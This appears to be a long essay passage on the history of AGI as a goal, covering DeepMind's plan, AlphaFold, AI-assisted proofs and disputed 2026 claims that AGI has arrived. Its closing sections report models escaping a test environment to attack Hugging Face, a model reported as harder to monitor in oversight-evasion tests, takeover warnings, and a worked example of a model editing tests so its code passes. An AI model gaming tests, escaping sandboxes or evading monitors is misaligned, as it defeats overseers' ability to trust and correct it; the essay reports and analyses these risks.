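Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of things people might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the chance of guessing correctly, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat that chance. If only one of four possible behaviours is human in each situation, guessing is right 25 per cent of the time. A program that is right 26 per cent of the time could be good enough, if the margin doesn't shrink too quickly as situations become more complicated. The method is also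 allowed to fail on most attempts. The claim that nobody can meet this standard is more striking because the standard is so low.

The proof works by showing that a fast method for Ingenia's problem would also solve a puzzle that is known to be hard:

1. In the puzzle, someone supplies examples, each a string of digits with a label of 0 or 1. They promise either that some small, fast program predicts every label correctly, or that no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. Work by Shuichi Hirahara in 2022 implies that no fast method can do this, on the standard assumption that a large family of similar problems has no fast solution.
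2. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method. Give it the puzzle's examples, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, then almost certainly none does.
5. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia's fast method can't exist.

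Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI built in the next few decades would be a "decoy" that might look human in casual tests but would be wrong in an enormous number of situations.

The mistake is in the second step. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, pointed out that Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, while the puzzle's examples can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. A method might learn how people behave and still fail on strings scrambled by a secret code. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists had essentially known since the 1980s. It doesn't show that no fast method can learn human behaviour.

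Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks that programs can already learn. If you replace "human behaviour" with "the labels on ImageNet photographs", every step stays the same, and the conclusion is that no program can learn to label the photographs, which programs have been learning to do since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Learning methods can work on these tasks because the tasks have structure. Photographs contain edges and surfaces, and people playing chess follow the rules of chess. A method's built-in tendencies can suit such patterns even if they would be useless on arbitrary ones. Legg and Hutter had given much the same answer to the "no free lunch" theorem in 2007.

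One could defend the proof by noting that people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, including ones that encrypt messages, so some human behaviour would be impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy replies that a machine's inability to predict a message encrypted with a secret key is neither surprising nor interesting. If the data include the steps written on paper, the task may become much easier. He claims only that nobody has proved that machines can't learn human-like behaviour, not that he has proved they can.

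Even if the proof had been correct, it would have shown less about AGI than van Rooij and colleagues claimed. Most definitions of AGI require a machine to do what people can do but allow it to do so differently. AlphaGo Zero played Go better than any human partly because it didn't always choose the moves a human would.

Van Rooij and colleagues also reject "makeism", the belief that building a mind is enough to explain one, and this objection doesn't depend on their proof. Different algorithms can sort a list of names into the same order, and likewise a machine that behaves like a person may work quite differently inside. This is a fair warning to the founders of DeepMind, who hoped to understand the mind by building AGI. But building AI programs has sometimes helped researchers understand the brain. The DeepMind researchers who found that dopamine cells predict a range of rewards got the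 idea from a program that played Atari games, then tested it on recordings from mice.

### What a vague goal is good for

Defenders of AGI can accept much of this and conclude that the field needs a better definition, not a different goal. Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars, and discussed the risks of each. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take this proposal seriously and admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they doubt that a careful definition would keep its meaning outside a research paper, because "intelligence" and "generality" already sound like promises to help with everything. Still, Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that he was surprised by how many accounts of AGI he found "incredibly thoughtful".

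Definitions have become sharper as research has continued. Chollet's grid puzzles gave researchers a precise way to test one part of general intelligence, and when models began to solve them, he moved on to games without instructions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that these tests just give companies another score to chase. They probably do, but researchers also learned something specific from each one about what the models could and couldn't do.

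People can also work together towards a goal before they can define it well. Doctors have spent generations trying to cure cancer, which turned out to be many diseases that need different treatments. The shared name still helped to attract money and talented people, as the term AGI did for DeepMind. But the comparison also gives supporters of AGI some reason for doubt, because intelligence may turn out to be many things too.

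The best defence of aiming at AGI is that general systems have outperformed many narrow ones on the tasks the narrow ones were built for. In 2018, someone who followed the advice to be specific might have built one program to translate, another to answer questions and a third to write code. A single language model now does all three, usually better than the separate programs of that time. Researchers who worked only on the separate tasks would have missed a large benefit of combining them.

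But the parts of that model came largely from people with specific goals. Jelinek's group at IBM predicted words in order to transcribe speech, and "Attention Is All You Need" justified the transformer by how well it translated. OpenAI, which was aiming at AGI, had the ambition to make such a network very large and try it on everything, and it could do so because others had worked on smaller problems.

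## 2020 to 2026: Whether general intelligence helps to solve everything else

DeepMind's founders wanted general intelligence mainly as a tool for science, so science is a fair test of their plan. If they were right, a general system should help with many scientific problems, and do so better than a separate tool for each. According to McDowell, Hassabis said in June 2026 that the "broad arcs" of the plan had gone "unbelievably well", but his favourite example, AlphaFold, is a narrow system.

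### From a string of letters to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 main kinds. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but what the protein does depends largely on the shape the chain folds into. Measuring that shape requires expensive equipment, and a single protein could take a doctoral student years. A computer can't try every possible shape, because an average protein has roughly 10³⁰⁰ of them.

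AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind unveiled in 2020, learned from about 150,000 protein shapes that biologists had measured over several decades. It starts by looking up similar proteins in other species. If the 80th amino acid is large wherever the 10th is small, and vice versa, the two probably touch in the folded protein, since a change to one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. AlphaFold gathers such clues in a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids.

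The program then updates the entries in groups of three, which helps make them geometrically consistent. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 4 from C, then A can't be more than 9 from C. The last part of the network places each amino acid in space, and the program feeds its answer back in a few times to refine it.

Every two years, biologists run a blind test called CASP, in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids that a prediction puts within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. The organisers consider a score of 90 about as good as an experiment. At CASP14 in 2020, the median score of DeepMind's AlphaFold was 92.4. On the hardest proteins it was 87.0, up from under 60 for the first version two years earlier. John Jumper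 and colleagues at DeepMind reported in Nature that AlphaFold's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team.

DeepMind later predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known, and helped put the predictions in a free database. About 4 million researchers now use AlphaFold, according to 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of a talk Hassabis gave at MIT. Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the other half went to David Baker, who designs new proteins.

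AlphaFold supports the founders' belief that AI could speed up science. But DeepMind solved the problem without solving intelligence first, which is evidence against the order of their plan. AlphaFold's designers built in a lot of knowledge about proteins, and it can't play Go or read a sentence. It does use attention, which Google's researchers had developed further for translating text. DeepMind's larger ambition also helped it get the money for staff and computers. That is a reason to credit the laboratory, but it is weak evidence for the value of general intelligence, which nobody had built yet. Baker's university group, which was not trying to build AGI, came close to AlphaFold's accuracy within months of hearing an outline of its design.

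Google DeepMind lists other successes of this kind, including weather forecasting, faster sorting algorithms and plasma control in fusion reactors. In each case, people picked a problem and adapted a learning method to it.

### One model, hundreds of problems

A better test of generality came in 2026, when AI began to settle questions that had defeated specialists. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved, calling it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison captures the shock, but Deep Blue could only play chess, while OpenAI's next release covered hundreds of problems at once.

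That release came in October. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) counts 372 results in 719 files. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta's report that most of the results came from a single prompt.

People chose the problems and wrote the prompts, but mostly left the rest to the model. Trying another problem usually took one more prompt. This is the best evidence so far for the idea of a "meta-solution", which works only if each additional problem takes little extra work once a general solver exists.

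Huiberts complained that OpenAI had failed to credit ideas properly and that the work contained errors serious enough to call for retractions. Huiberts also argued that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are well known. If experts have to spend weeks working that out for each manuscript, getting a usable result takes much more work than writing one prompt, though it may still take less than solving the problem from scratch.

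### Primes, waves and a chain of a thousand steps

In August 2026, a research version of Anthropic's model Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. It failed, but Anthropic reported that the attempt had produced a new result on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had found.

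The hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number n, about one number in every ln n is prime, so near a million about one in 14 is. Adding up these chances for every number up to x gives an estimate of how many primes are below x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by only 38,263. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the estimate always stays this close.

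In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the error to the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which he extended to complex numbers, those with a real and an imaginary part. Apart from some harmless exceptions, each point where the function equals zero adds a wave to the error. The height of the wave grows roughly like x raised to the real part of that point. Riemann guessed that the real part is always 1/2. In that case the error never grows much faster than √x, and at a trillion it can't exceed about 1.1 million. A zero with a real part of 0.7 would add a wave that grows like x^0.7, which at a trillion is about 250 times √x.

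The new proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in the late 1960s for a simpler relative of the problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, with each zero repeated several times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If there are N solutions and each is repeated m times, then

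N ≤ D / m

If a polynomial has degree 1,000 and each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. More repeats lower the limit. But a repeated zero has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers, because finding one would be like taking the derivative of a whole number.

Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he steered the work to the part of number theory where they might also apply. Claude then got well ahead of him by proposing to replace the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For the primes up to X, it suggested a chain of about √X steps, or about a thousand steps for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected the idea to astonish other mathematicians.

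He released 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. Lean is a language in which a computer can check that each step of a proof follows from definitions and earlier results. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks 17 million lines is probably more Lean than people had ever written.

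The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people reported that the code compiled. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, not a subtly different one that might have been much easier to prove. Several programs then checked the logic.

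Joachim Breitner wrote one of those programs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that by 2026 AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked, but he still built a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

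It is hard to divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) could not tell how much of his success with AI came from skill and how much from better models and more computing power, but guessed that both contributed. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months, so the proof is evidence of what a general model can do with an expert. OpenAI's October results are better evidence of what such a model can do almost alone.

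Mathematicians also want to understand a proof, and nobody fully understands this one yet. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked that month's AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them, with a human-readable proof about fluid flow at the top and the Riemann proof at the bottom. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument a great deal.

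### Drugs take longer to check

AI progressed more easily in mathematics partly because a computer can check the answers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that similar methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That seems plausible, but the time and cost of a test matter too. The Lean community checked 17 million lines in about a day, while a new drug needs years of tests in people, and a failure doesn't always show which part of the idea was wrong.

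Hassabis made a similar distinction at MIT on 3 December 2026. He expected fields with checkable answers to advance first, while the physical sciences would still need laboratory experiments. He thought medicine was held back by too little data about drugs and by the time clinical trials take. KQED's *AI Was Going to Revolutionize Medicine. So Where Are the Drugs?* describes the bargain AI developers have offered the public, in which new treatments will eventually make up for the disruption. Progress in medicine matters more to that bargain than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

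Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, is the most direct attempt to keep the promise of using AI to solve other problems. The company has agreements with the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis and raised $600 million in 2025. Hassabis first hoped to have a drug in clinical trials by the end of 2025, then moved the target to the end of 2026. A drug that entered trials by then would still be years from approval. Isomorphic has not yet shown that its methods produce better medicines, but six years is a very short time to expect approved drugs from AlphaFold 2.

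Suppose that finding a promising drug molecule takes four years and testing it takes eight. An AI that found the molecule overnight would cut the total from twelve years to eight. Choosing better molecules could help more, because about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If the success rate rose from 10 to 20 per cent, companies would need an average of five attempts for each approved drug instead of ten.

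To choose better, researchers need to know much more than the shape of one protein. AlphaFold 3 predicts how pairs of molecules interact, but processes in a cell involve long cascades of many molecules. In Hassabis and Manyika, Hassabis describes his hope for a "virtual cell" that scientists could experiment on far faster than a real one, using the laboratory mainly to confirm results. He would start with a single pathway, then perhaps a yeast cell. A virtual cell would give medicine something closer to the fast simulator that game programs had, but researchers would have to get the biology right before they could trust the simulation, whereas the rules of Go were known exactly from the start.

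### What Hassabis thinks is missing

Hassabis told the MIT audience that current systems still lacked the consistency and originality they would need to count as AGI. A model that handles very difficult problems can still make elementary mistakes. On originality, he said that proposing something like the Riemann hypothesis is often much harder than proving it.

Inconsistency does the least harm where a program can catch the errors, as the proof checker Lean can in mathematics. If a model gets 98 per cent of its calculations right and its errors are independent, a project that depends on 20 calculations will have all of them right only about two times in three. People's Daily Online's *When AI predicts what works, but not why* (2026) reports that a chatbot recommended four restaurants in Hangzhou to the chemist Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize in 2013. He had to check on foot, and none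 of them existed. A made-up fact about how a drug behaves in the body would be much harder to discover.

To test originality, Hassabis has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. He has also asked whether an AI could invent a game as elegant as Go. These are good tests of whether a machine can match the best human thinking, but almost every physicist alive in 1910 would have failed the first. Claude's chain of theta lifts suggests that models can already have surprising ideas when working on a problem someone else has posed.

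The lack of originality may matter less to the founders' plan than the inconsistency. Doctors already want to cure Alzheimer's disease and engineers already want fusion power, so a machine could do a great deal of good without meeting Hassabis's harder standard, which is to find a question that nobody had thought to ask. It would probably still need original ideas along the way.

### Would narrow tools have done as well?

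A system designed specifically to predict protein shapes was probably the best choice, because the problem has the same kind of input and output every time and biologists had spent decades collecting examples to learn from. Biologists still use AlphaFold for this, even though language models can discuss protein folding at length.

The comparison is harder in mathematics, because nobody has given a narrow theorem prover as much money and computing power as Claude has received. Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad allow a rough comparison. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof, together with a separate program for geometry, reached the silver-medal standard after people translated the problems into formal language. The following year, a version of Google's general model Gemini reached the gold-medal standard. That suggests an advantage for generality, but Gemini also benefited from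 another year of research and faced different problems.

The Riemann proof is better evidence that breadth helped. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. A program trained only to complete formal proofs might have managed many of the individual steps, but somebody would probably have had to suggest adapting Stepanov's old method and explain how to do it. Alpöge could discuss unfinished ideas with Claude in English, then use it to write the formal code.

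Even so, the result depended on a narrow tool. Lean can't devise a proof like this one, but without it, mathematicians would have had to trust 250,000 pages or spend years reading them. General models are likely to be most useful for problems that cross several fields or have too few examples to train a specialised system. They can also use specialised programs, as a chemist might use AlphaFold, so there is less need to choose between general and specialised systems than there was in 2010.

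At MIT, Hassabis said he would ideally have liked an international collaboration similar to CERN to take the last steps towards AGI carefully, while specialised systems such as AlphaFold brought benefits in science and medicine with less risk. That would have meant solving much of "everything else" before finishing the work on intelligence.

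## 2026: Claims that AGI has arrived, and calls to stop

When Hassabis told his MIT audience in December 2026 that current systems fell short of AGI, two of the industry's best-known executives had already said the opposite. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model trained on more than 100,000 graphics chips in Texas. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived.

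Brockman's claim was vaguer than the headlines. Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said it no longer triggered anything in a contract. A declaration could once have cost a lot of money, because OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft gave the word legal consequences, but by September it cost nothing and helped to promote a new product. Altman had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

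Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, told the Financial Times that it was too early to say AGI had been achieved (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). He works for a competitor, so he isn't a neutral judge either, but he had already said what would convince him. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his two-part test. The system must first pass all the cognitive tasks that people typically can do. Teams of people then spend months looking for weak points, with full access to every detail of the system, and must find none. Nobody could have completed this test in the three days between Astra's release and Huang's post.

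### One model, two scores

The AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI, and noted that none is generally accepted. Some of these tests are very different from anything OpenAI had measured. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee, which Astra can't attempt because it has no body. Another test requires a robot to take a university degree, and a third requires a machine to do ordinary jobs.

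Astra's scores vary widely across the tests that OpenAI did report. It got 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9 per cent on a test of work at a computer's command line and 41.4 per cent on one called AutomationBench. The Society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI says that a stronger internal model produced the company's proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, and that Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

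Brockman's best evidence was ARC-AGI-3, Chollet's set of small games without instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal, work out how things behave and plan how to win. People can solve all the games, while the leading models had been scoring about 1 per cent. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one set-up and 99.9 per cent with another.

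The two set-ups differ in what the model keeps between moves. A language model normally receives each move as a new request, and in the standard set-up it can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The other set-up, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. For example, if Astra worked out on its tenth move that red switches open red doors but did not write this down, it might have to rediscover the rule in the standard set-up but would still have it with the adapter.

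The adapter is arguably closer to how a person plays, since people remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies, because each company's adapter works differently. OpenAI's launch publicity used the higher figure, and some reporters compared it with the 7.8 per cent scored by OpenAI's earlier model, Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the standard set-up, and admits that the site's own coverage made the same mistake. On the standard set-up, the fair comparison is 62.7 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which is still an enormous improvement.

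Later results show how much the choice matters. The table combines these figures with the December scores in Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard set-up (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

With the adapter, Google's Gemini 4 Argon almost matches OpenAI's newer model, but with the standard set-up it is 20 points behind.

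Marcus, the psychologist who had argued in 2018 that AI would need explicit symbols, felt vindicated by how Astra played. ARC Prize found that the model wrote down each game's workings as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) still denied that success on the test proved AGI, and suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He was right that symbols would help, but Astra produced them itself after a kind of training he had expected to fall short, so the result also partly supports his opponents.

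### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra's scores on computer tasks don't show whether it meets this definition, because a score of 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench doesn't mean that it can do 41.4 per cent of jobs. OpenAI has a more relevant test, GDPval, which compares a model's work with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. But EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra. GDPval also tests only knowledge work, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that Astra can do hands-on work such as building and cooking. If physical work counts, Astra almost certainly doesn't meet the definition. It may be close on office work alone, but OpenAI has not shown that it outperforms people at most of it.

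The DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched that month, counts a system as AGI only if it has all of the human brain's cognitive abilities. One clear failure is therefore enough to show that a system is not AGI. The institute said in its launch essay that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, so by this standard AGI had not arrived. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

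Chollet's definition of AGI, as ARC Prize words it, is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has its strongest case under this definition, because it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. That measures only efficiency in actions, and the adapter run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000. (The standard runs cost less at maximum effort, $26,098, than at medium effort, $48,090, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves when it thought harder.) Chollet's formula also takes account of prior knowledge and experience, and Astra had read far more than any player. The definition covers every human skill, while the results show efficient learning in only one kind of unfamiliar game. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

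Other definitions put the date years earlier or later. Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models. He distinguishes the breadth of a system's abilities from their quality. The early models were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, one of the older AGI researchers, wants a system that learns much better than people after reading far less, which no language model does.

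*A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to replace such arguments with a score. It takes a well-educated adult as the standard and adapts psychologists' tests of ten areas of thinking, such as reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57. The lowest scores were for long-term memory, which fits Sutton's complaint that language models don't learn from their work after release. The ARC games don't test this, because what Astra learns in a game disappears when the game ends.

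Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees with Huang but sets a much lower bar. The first stage in the criteria Forrester published a year earlier requires a system to work effectively in one domain under close supervision. Astra meets that standard, but so do many systems that hardly anyone would call general. Forrester does have a fair complaint about the sceptics. Marcus's bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage covers ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-quality discoveries. Most people could never do the harder ones, so a system could fail the test and still match a typical person.

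This evidence does not support Huang's claim. Astra is general in that it can attempt a very wide range of tasks, and it is superhuman at some of them. But neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition of AGI that would let anyone check the claim, and Astra has not met any of the three more demanding definitions.

### Hassabis changes jobs

DeepMind had changed its leadership a month before Astra. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced the changes to staff on 5 August. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chair of Google DeepMind. He is also chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who co-wrote the 2013 Atari paper, took over running the laboratory. As chair, Hassabis could spend more time on science and on what AGI would mean for society.

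The DeepMind Institute opened on 16 September with Legg as managing editor and Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, as the other directors. It publishes essays and does not build AI. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum where researchers inside and outside Google can discuss how AGI will affect society. One of the institute's first essays assesses eleven economic policies, and another discusses what sort of society people should want. In a third, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for keeping AI reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for signs of scheming.

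That last subject was topical because OpenAI had just acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. The institute can argue that companies should avoid making models harder to monitor, but it can't stop them. By contrast, the ethics board that DeepMind negotiated when Google bought it was supposed to control the technology. The institute's essays don't represent Google's official view, so the writers have more freedom, but the essays don't commit Google to anything.

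### How expectations moved

In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts when machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. Katja Grace and colleagues later asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The last column gives the year by which the respondents as a group saw a 50 per cent chance of machines reaching the level they were asked about.

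| Survey | Respondents | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The questions and the people were different, so the jump from 2040 to 2061 does not show that experts became more pessimistic. The change between 2022 and 2023 is more informative because the question was the same. The date moved 13 years closer in one year, during which ChatGPT came out.

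The exact dates in these surveys are unreliable. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and got 2047. When they asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, they got 2116. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every job soon afterwards, so a small change of wording moved the answer by 69 years. Most AI researchers are not forecasters, and their answers are better evidence of the direction of opinion than of when AGI will arrive.

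Hassabis's estimates of the time left until AGI have shortened mainly because time has passed. He has described DeepMind as a 20-year project from the start, which puts the end in about 2030, and most of his estimates since 2023 are compatible with that date. In 2015 he said that AI worth worrying about was decades away. In 2023 he thought AGI might be a few years off, or perhaps within a decade, and in 2025 he said five to ten years. In July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called it "probably only a few short years away."

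Other people did change their minds in the autumn. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The group now expects an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest date had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. The group's forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Three days later Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had debated Sutton, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was most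 of a decade away or more.

The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, and Patel was impressed by the progress in mathematics. Both arguments depend on the speed-up spreading to the rest of AI research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 to write code and 60 to run experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 64 days. To shorten it much further, AI would also have to choose better experiments or manage with fewer of them. Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments to run, so progress in their field may be a poor guide to progress in AI research.

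The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed on whether AI is speeding up its own development. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the laboratory found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. In an interview reported by The News International at the end of November, Kavukcuoglu said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the recent gains.

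The researcher Ege Erdil gave the slow forecast in a debate that Patel published on 27 November. His median date for full automation was 2040, but even he saw about a 20 per cent chance that AI would rapidly improve itself past every human expert before 2029, within about two years of the debate. In 2016 his forecast would have put him among the optimists.

### The old forecasts together

The founders and their critics made enough definite forecasts to compare.

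| Forecast | Who and when | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An even chance of human-level AI by 2028 | Legg, 2011 | Open |
| A basic "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019 | Legg, 2011 | About three years late |
| Whole-brain emulation at least 50 years away | Hassabis, 2010 | Right so far |
| Human-level AI perhaps hundreds of years away | Ng, 2015–17 | Almost certainly wrong |
| No superintelligence within ten years | All 80 AAAI Fellows, 2016 | Right |
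| No superintelligence within 25 years | 74 of the 80 Fellows, 2016 | Open |
| Capable robots in ordinary homes a long way off | Brooks, 2018 | Right so far |
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Marcus, 2026 | Right so far, by demanding definitions |

The founders made better predictions about what software would be able to do, while the sceptics made better ones about robots and anything with a short deadline. People who say that something won't happen soon are usually right in the short run, so the sceptics' successes are a little less impressive than they look. Ng's mistake is more serious because it would have led people to ignore the subject altogether.

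Legg's main forecast gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. The forecast will be easier to judge after that, but AGI arriving in time would be more informative than AGI not arriving. Ng never gave a number, but someone who believed his comparison with overpopulation on Mars might have said 2 per cent. If AGI arrives by 2028, Legg will have given that outcome 25 times the probability that the sceptic did. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have given that outcome only about twice the probability that Legg did, 98 per cent against 50. Legg could then still turn out to have been the better guide, particularly if AGI came in 2031.

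### From "too early" to "too dangerous"

For most of DeepMind's history, critics said that AGI was too far off to work on, but by autumn 2026 the loudest critics thought it was too close. Many of the results that proved the earlier critics wrong also strengthened the later objection, because each new success makes AGI look closer.

People had worried about the dangers of AI from the start. In 2011 Legg ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, and in Grace's 2023 survey the median respondent put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent. Then systems began to misbehave outside the laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a test had escaped from their restricted environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack,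 apparently mainly to learn how the test would be scored.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training from human feedback, based his warning on this sort of behaviour. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading.

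The formula that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task. Three solve it honestly, and one cheats by editing the tests so that they always pass. All four pass the grader, so the formula gives each the same advantage, 1.73, and training strengthens the cheating as much as each honest solution. Now suppose the task is too hard and only the cheat "succeeds". The average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the cheat's advantage is 3.87. In this example, training rewards cheating more than twice as strongly when the model can't do the task properly.

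Better graders can catch some of this, and a model that cheats on tests won't necessarily try to take over the world. Christiano's conclusion also requires that the habit of chasing scores carries over to new situations, that the models become able to resist correction, and that people give them enough access to do so. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for the first of these. The three-year estimate is a personal judgement, and other experts would give a much longer one.

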